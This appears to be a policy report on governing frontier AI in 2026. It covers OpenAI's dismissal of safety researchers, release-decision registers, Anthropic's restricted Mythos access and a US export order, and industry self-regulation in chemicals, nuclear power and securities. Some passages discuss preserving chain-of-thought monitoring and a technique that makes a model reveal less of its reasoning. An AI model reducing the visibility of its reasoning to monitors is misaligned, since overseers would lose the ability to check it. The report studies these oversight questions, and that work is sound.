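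Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, sees Meta as a warning about self-governance. She writes that the company's initiatives, which began around 2018, seemed meant more to head off government scrutiny than to oversee the company. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that Meta had been concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. She wants officials to enforce existing liability and consumer protection laws against AI companies, and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

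The trials show that a company can let outsiders review its decisions about posts while hiding harm caused by the design of its products. They do not prove that Congress would have acted sooner without Meta's initiatives, since it has failed to regulate many industries that never set up a board. Yoshino and Lemos agree with Khan that legislation is needed, but disagree with her over whether a company's own board is a useful addition to the law or an excuse for delaying it. The answer may depend on whether legislators keep working on the law after the board is set up.

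### When employees object

Employees can warn a board, refuse to do the work or tell outsiders what they have seen. In 2023, OpenAI employees overruled the directors by threatening to leave together, though they did it to restore a chief executive, not to delay a model. An individual employee has much less power. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote in a letter that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which cites *The New York Times* for the exchange.

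On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate it independently. All three wanted developers to preserve their ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

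According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

Their more detailed accounts concern three different sets of events:

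- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
- **Balesni** had shared a proposal for protecting chain-of-thought monitoring with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. He said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets first.
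- **Wang** said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful while revealing less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says that security staff suspected Greenblatt of being the source, examined the researchers' phones and found that some had set their messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that its use was not the only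 reason for the firings. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself.

OpenAI has not published its evidence. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes OpenAI's full statement, which refers to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. A company can have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders then cannot tell who is right. Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI may have enforced its confidentiality rules without meaning to punish anyone's views on safety, and colleagues may still have learned that they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator.

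Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their complaint to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor models, write clear rules for employees who work with external organisations, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for excluding METR.

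In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of that pledge. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

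Members of Congress asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Some laws now protect whistleblowers, but even a well-protected employee can only report a danger, and someone else has to stop the release. Employees also can't easily speak for the people a model affects, and those people have no right to know what employees reported.

### A register of release decisions

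OpenAI's committee delayed two models, which outsiders know only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers routinely record such decisions. Before acting on an important decision, the company would write down who made it, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later it would add what happened.

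The register would cover the final decision to launch and the company's earlier choices about which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible and said whether anyone had objected and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record and keep the objectors' names confidential.

Suppose an evaluator warns a week before a launch that the model sometimes explains how to make a poison. The head of research approves the launch anyway and writes that a filter blocks those answers. The public entry would name the head of research and note that someone had objected. If people later used the model to make the poison, reviewers would judge whether the filter had been a good enough reason at the time. They would not treat the bad outcome as proof of a bad decision, because managers who fear blame for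 every accident will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result and how many releases were stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative. A company with no stopped releases may have a weak check, or it may have dealt with problems earlier. The figures would also show the public how often a developer heard an objection and went ahead anyway.

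A developer could start a register without a law or its rivals' agreement, and without revealing how its models work. But the independent supervisor does not exist yet. Until it does, the company would hold the full record and know who had objected, which would do little to reassure OpenAI's remaining safety staff. Three of the four people behind the proposal also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

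A register could not halt a release or give outsiders a right of appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave those powers to later stages, when a contract, and eventually a law, would let a supervisor inside each laboratory stop specified actions. They found that no laboratory had yet said who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI could make a modest start by publishing the names of the two models its committee delayed, with the dates and reasons.

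## Claude Mythos and Fable: access decided by a company, then by a government

In April 2026, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model. By the end of June, the US Commerce Department was deciding who could use the model's successor. Because both decisions concerned the same company and closely related models, they allow an unusually direct comparison of private and government control.

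### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill also makes it very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Nolan (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

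Such a model can help both defenders who repair software and attackers who break into it. Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, so it withheld the model from the public and gave a chosen group access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

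On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wanted more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and favoured suppliers whose code many others use. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

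These criteria are reasonable, but they favour large markets. An attack on a small country's water system could be a disaster for everyone who lives there while affecting far fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic did not treat that number as a strict minimum, but it announced no method for making the estimates and no way for a rejected organisation to appeal.

The programme was also tiny compared with the need. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even at the low end of that range, 200 partners would be about one in a thousand of them.

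### What the partners found

By 22 May the first partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

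Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were serious. If the same proportion held for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. The model overrated the severity of many flaws, but it still found far more than the maintainers could handle.

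Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and by its count they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repaired their own code faster, which is a reason to give access first to the owners of important software, since they can fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer.

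### Who was left out

Some of the omissions were surprising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants defend themselves against hackers, had no access to Mythos, though the National Security Agency was already using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and it was unclear whether turmoil inside the agency had kept it from getting access sooner.

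European agencies had less access to the model. According to The Decoder, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute did test it, and found it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

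The European Central Bank called a meeting of euro-area banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software that many of them used. The Next Web suggests that this pressure and demands from finance ministers and the European Commission changed Anthropic's mind about giving the EU access. Competition may also have helped. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was still resisting.

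Smaller organisations had less influence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that Glasswing excluded many organisations and that its confidentiality terms stopped partners from warning them about flaws. In his letter, he wrote that a large hospital, for example, should be able to alert smaller ones using similar software (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2026). Anthropic replied that partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026).

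In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from it without using the model. But they depended on a partner choosing to tell them, and a small clinic could not put as much pressure on Anthropic as a member of Congress or a central bank could.

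### Should Anthropic have been the one to choose?

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, like Hatheway, objects to relying on one company's restraint, because no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants independent reviewers to examine a developer's safety argument before release.

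*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a slightly different complaint, about how partners are chosen. It accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, whether the criteria are public, and what people can do if they are denied access. With Glasswing, Anthropic set the levels and partly explained its criteria, and anyone it turned down could only lobby the company.

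Anthropic's defenders can reply that an open release would have been worse, and the repair figures support them. A public release would have let attackers look for flaws while maintainers were still struggling to fix the ones Anthropic had reported privately. Restricting access did not remove the danger entirely, since Just Security cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

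That is an argument for restricting access, though, and the critics mostly agree with it. They object to a single company choosing the users.

A better reply is that no public body was ready to choose who got access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. The EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August. California's frontier-model law, in force since January, required disclosure but gave regulators no power to stop a release. CAISI, the federal testing office, could examine the model but had no authority to decide who could use it. Waiting for one of them to set up a selection process would have delayed repairs to software that billions of people use.

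This reply is convincing for the first few weeks but less so for the June expansion. By then, Anthropic could have published its criteria, invited applications, explained its refusals and asked outsiders to review disputed cases. The board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for research access was a possible model, and setting one up would not have required a law.

A company's restraint is also temporary, as GPT-2 showed and the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it could not settle who should have access once several developers were making that choice.

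### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. When a request looked dangerous, the safeguards passed it to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order applied wherever they were and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The Miami Herald reports that the company could have faced criminal as well as civil penalties if it had not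 complied.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic considered the problem minor and thought the government had overreacted. If Sacks is right, the episode also shows a limit of voluntary cooperation, because the company and the government had no agreed way to settle a disagreement about a danger.

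Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Anthropic became subject to the licence requirement ten days after the executive order of 2 June on voluntary early access for the government, which had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

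Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by pointing to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, whereas the regulation Commerce cited covers military intelligence users from a specified group of countries.

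It also questions whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The export rules cover the release of technology, but a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

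### What happened to users abroad

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) also reports that a European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that two leading French politicians urged Europeans to back their own AI companies.

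Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took that access away within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. Chatham House also argues that cutting off allied safety institutes makes it harder for countries to collect evidence about shared risks and respond to a crisis together.

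The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early Glasswing partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview despite the shutdown. American customers of the new models lost access along with foreigners only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart.

Even a ban that worked exactly as written would have been a blunt way to stop attackers. Suppose a model has a million users, 600,000 of them foreign, and 100 users want to attack somebody, 80 of them foreign. Excluding foreigners cuts off those 80, along with 599,920 people who meant no harm, and leaves 20 attackers with access. This could still be worthwhile if the 80 could do terrible damage with this model and very little with any other, but it would make little sense if they could do much the same with another model.

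### A partial return, with conditions

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were more than 100 of them, all companies and federal agencies based in the United States. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

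Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports three conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

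*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail about Anthropic's side of the bargain. The company says it strengthened the safeguards, and it promises to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promises staff and computing power to support the testing. This should make the tests better, but the government will partly rely on the company's resources to check the company's models.

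In the same announcement, Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led another part of the Commerce Department to restrict the model. The department has not published the assessment behind its order, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers and the officials disagreed or were answering different questions.

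The law firm Spencer Fane criticises the 30 June letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) for leaving out criteria for bringing the controls back. The letter also guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no part in the negotiations and received no protection against another shutdown.

Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain for more. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and investors would not like a company whose main product the government could switch off. RUSI worries that companies negotiating alone, without a common standard to appeal to, will let the government shape their products and access rules. This is close to the reverse of regulatory capture, because the regulator gains influence over the company through private deals.

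### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

On 26 June, the day Commerce approved the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each participant. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and was limiting the release at its request. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. But the White House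 made its request two weeks after that order, and it must have been difficult to refuse.

OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The company had thought it might need to release the model gradually, but it had not expected such a short list or government approval of individual customers. It accepted the limits as a temporary step but objected to making them permanent because they kept the model from ordinary users, security teams and foreign partners.

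CAISI ran more tests, and Commerce then approved a public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The model came out on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. The delay was modest and gave the government time for checks it evidently wanted. But there were still no binding standards for such releases, so other developers could not tell from this case how long their own models would have to wait.

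### A narrower circle under government control

For several weeks in 2026, access became less fair when a government took over the decision from a company. People who want governments to make release decisions often hope that this will make access fairer or give more of the public a say.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
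| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met the security requirements | Anthropic, after discussions with the government and others |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: a small group of partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nobody | Commerce barred foreigners; Anthropic shut off everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: over 100 American organisations | Commerce |
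| 26 June | GPT-5.6: around 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval of participants |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again | Anthropic, after Commerce lifted the controls |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6: the public | OpenAI, after Commerce approved the launch |

Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a small group on 9 June, so the government's list of more than 100 may have been longer than the company's. The clearer difference is in nationality, since Anthropic had been moving towards foreign partners and the first government list had none.

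In April, before the order, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. The company replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Its June expansion was larger than the one the White House had opposed.

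Anthropic and the American government have different incentives when deciding who gets access. Anthropic wants foreign customers, and an attack on software abroad can hurt its partners. American officials answer to American voters, who will blame them if a foreign spy misuses a model but are unlikely to notice if a hospital in another country cannot repair its systems. Moving the decision from a company to a national government can therefore leave foreigners with less access and no more influence, though officials may still be right to restrict access.

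Government control offered more ways to object than company control did. Legion, a legal software start-up, sued on 23 June after members of its development team in Canada lost access, according to SC Media UK. An organisation that Anthropic had left out of Glasswing would have struggled to find a legal claim. Officials also had to answer to Congress. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, acknowledged that the order had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications receive. He said the rules did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

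These routes were slow for an order that took effect within hours, and they were much easier to use from inside the United States. A foreign hospital could ask its own government to complain, but the hospital had no representative on the committee that questioned Kessler.

### What a fair process would contain

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the order met none of these standards.

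Days before his own company lost access to a model, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models and for protection against political favouritism. Several members of Congress from both parties also wanted clearer rules. This is some evidence against regulatory capture, which a sceptic could again suspect.

Four of them, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), amount to an outline of a fair process. They asked what evidence the department had, who had tested the model, and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what it had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide.

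A process like this could still be quick in an emergency. A law could let an official suspend a model for a few days, then require published reasons, a hearing and an independent decision on whether to extend the suspension. Officials might have to keep some evidence secret, but a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could still examine it. The Commerce order imposed the quick suspension without the later steps. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models, and the industry has proposed a body to test them.

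Kessler was less enthusiastic about new rules. He expected the government to develop some, but told the hearing that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not take part voluntarily. After the events of June, developers would have good reason to consider those tools when deciding whether to volunteer their next model.

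### Allies after the controls

Foreign agencies did not immediately get the same access as American ones after the controls were lifted. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about restoring Mythos 5 to international partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing it only around September, about three months after Anthropic's offer, and did not receive the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to the export controls and to long negotiations over the terms of access.

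Britain's AI Security Institute also did not get access to Mythos 5.1, although it had been among the first foreign organisations to test the original Mythos. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute before release but gave similar American organisations access. A company can therefore narrow access without a formal order, though the reports do not establish whether pressure from Washington played a part.

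European officials are trying to make access more predictable. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would address developers' concerns about leaks, but it would be of little use without models to test. The University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington might have protected ENISA from the June order, but the British institute would also have needed a promise from Anthropic to get Mythos 5.1.

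## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and securities

The dispute over Mythos and Fable was about whether a company or a government should choose a model's users. In several older industries, competitors instead set up a body to police them all. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) recommends the nuclear industry's version for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. But in the chemical industry, members of a safety programme did no better than companies outside it.

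### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that companies acted together because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

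Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Companies had to set up these practices but did not have to achieve specific results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

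Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

### Did members pollute less?

American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated the normal releases for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

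The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. One weakness of the study is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

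Companies also chose whether to join. If those that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, membership would look harmful even if it was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant also comes under the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. That plant's later pollution is therefore a fairer test of the programme.

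In a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would wipe out three to four years of progress.

The exact size of the effect is doubtful. The method assumes that a cleaner technique at one plant does not spread to the company's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft with fewer plants, found no general difference in pollution per employee. It found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. Still, neither they nor King and Lenox found that members did better.

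Both studies cover the years before outsiders checked the members. The industry told The Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution results are therefore evidence against a pledge without outside checks, but not against the later programme.

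### Toy example 4: a pledge that attracts polluters

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer mainly attracts the people who are worst for whoever makes it. Suppose joining a safety programme costs a company 3 a year. Membership is worth 10 to a heavy polluter, because it helps fend off lawsuits and inspections, but only 2 to a clean company that nobody suspects. If nobody checks, the polluter gains 7 by joining and the clean company would lose 1, so the programme attracts mainly polluters.

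Now suppose inspectors make every member clean up, which would cost the polluter 12. It would lose 5 by joining (10 − 3 − 12 = −5), so it stays out. The public can now trust membership as a sign of good conduct, which may make it worth 6 to the clean company, which joins and gains 3. But the polluter keeps polluting, and will join and clean up only if staying out costs it more than 5, perhaps because insurers refuse to cover non-members.

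King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies were also more likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. They found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join after 1990.

### Inspectors from other power companies

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other nuclear plants realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is based on more than a hundred interviews and takes its title from this shared risk. The blogger Devanney points out that federal liability law also made the owners, in effect, insurers of each other.

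The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more writing and reviewing its report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, though those joining for a single inspection could not come from the company under review. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with known problems. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire experts whom a public agency could not afford.

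The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At dinner afterwards, INPO recognized only the plants with a 1.

The owners' mutual insurance company could also see the grades, and it charged the best sites less. It would probably have considered withdrawing cover from any company that left INPO, which made being outside INPO very expensive. Even so, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

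INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants. It met the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants, which the NRC could then order to close. Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depended on that power. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, describing what had gone wrong. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

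That was partly true, because INPO had been warning the company for three years. After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the chief executive that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5 and called its standards "unacceptably low", but the plant stayed open. In late 1986 INPO gave it a 4. The NRC had also criticised the management, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

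On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that the agency had received information that month that control room operators were sleeping on duty, playing video games and sometimes leaving the room unattended. The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, while Pate, in his letter, credits six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to help make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act.

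INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5 that September, and a panel of executives from other companies rejected Philadelphia Electric's attempt to blame the operators. In his letter, Pate held top management responsible and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's board called a special meeting to consider it, then announced management changes, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988). In August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, which the NRC (1988) described as its largest ever for a power company.

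Rees sees INPO as a powerful force for safety, and Peach Bottom became a symbol of its influence within the industry. INPO could explain what was wrong and help to remove the people responsible, but its warnings had failed for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant and made the problem impossible to ignore.

American plants became safer after 1979, with far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns. INPO probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care because every owner joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

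### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, is closer to a public agency. It took its present form in 2007, when two older self-regulatory bodies merged. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, registers brokers, inspects firms and punishes offenders. Its money comes mainly from fees on those firms and brokers.

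FINRA says its board has 23 seats: 12 for members of the public, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. The public members must have no material business relationship with a broker. But the board appoints them, and PIABA complains in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many have spent long careers in the securities industry, while advocates for investors rarely get a seat. PIABA has an interest in the matter because it represents lawyers who sue brokers, but anyone can check the members' careers.

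FINRA must submit rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. In 2021, even a plan to replace a $55 training fee charged every three years with an $18 annual fee had to go to the SEC before it took effect (FINRA, 2021). The process can be fairly quick. The SEC approved a change to the membership of FINRA's appeals council seven weeks after FINRA filed it (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, 2016).

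FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and bar brokers from the industry. It can also order firms to repay customers. According to FINRA, it ordered American Portfolios Financial Services to return $4.6 million. A firm or broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

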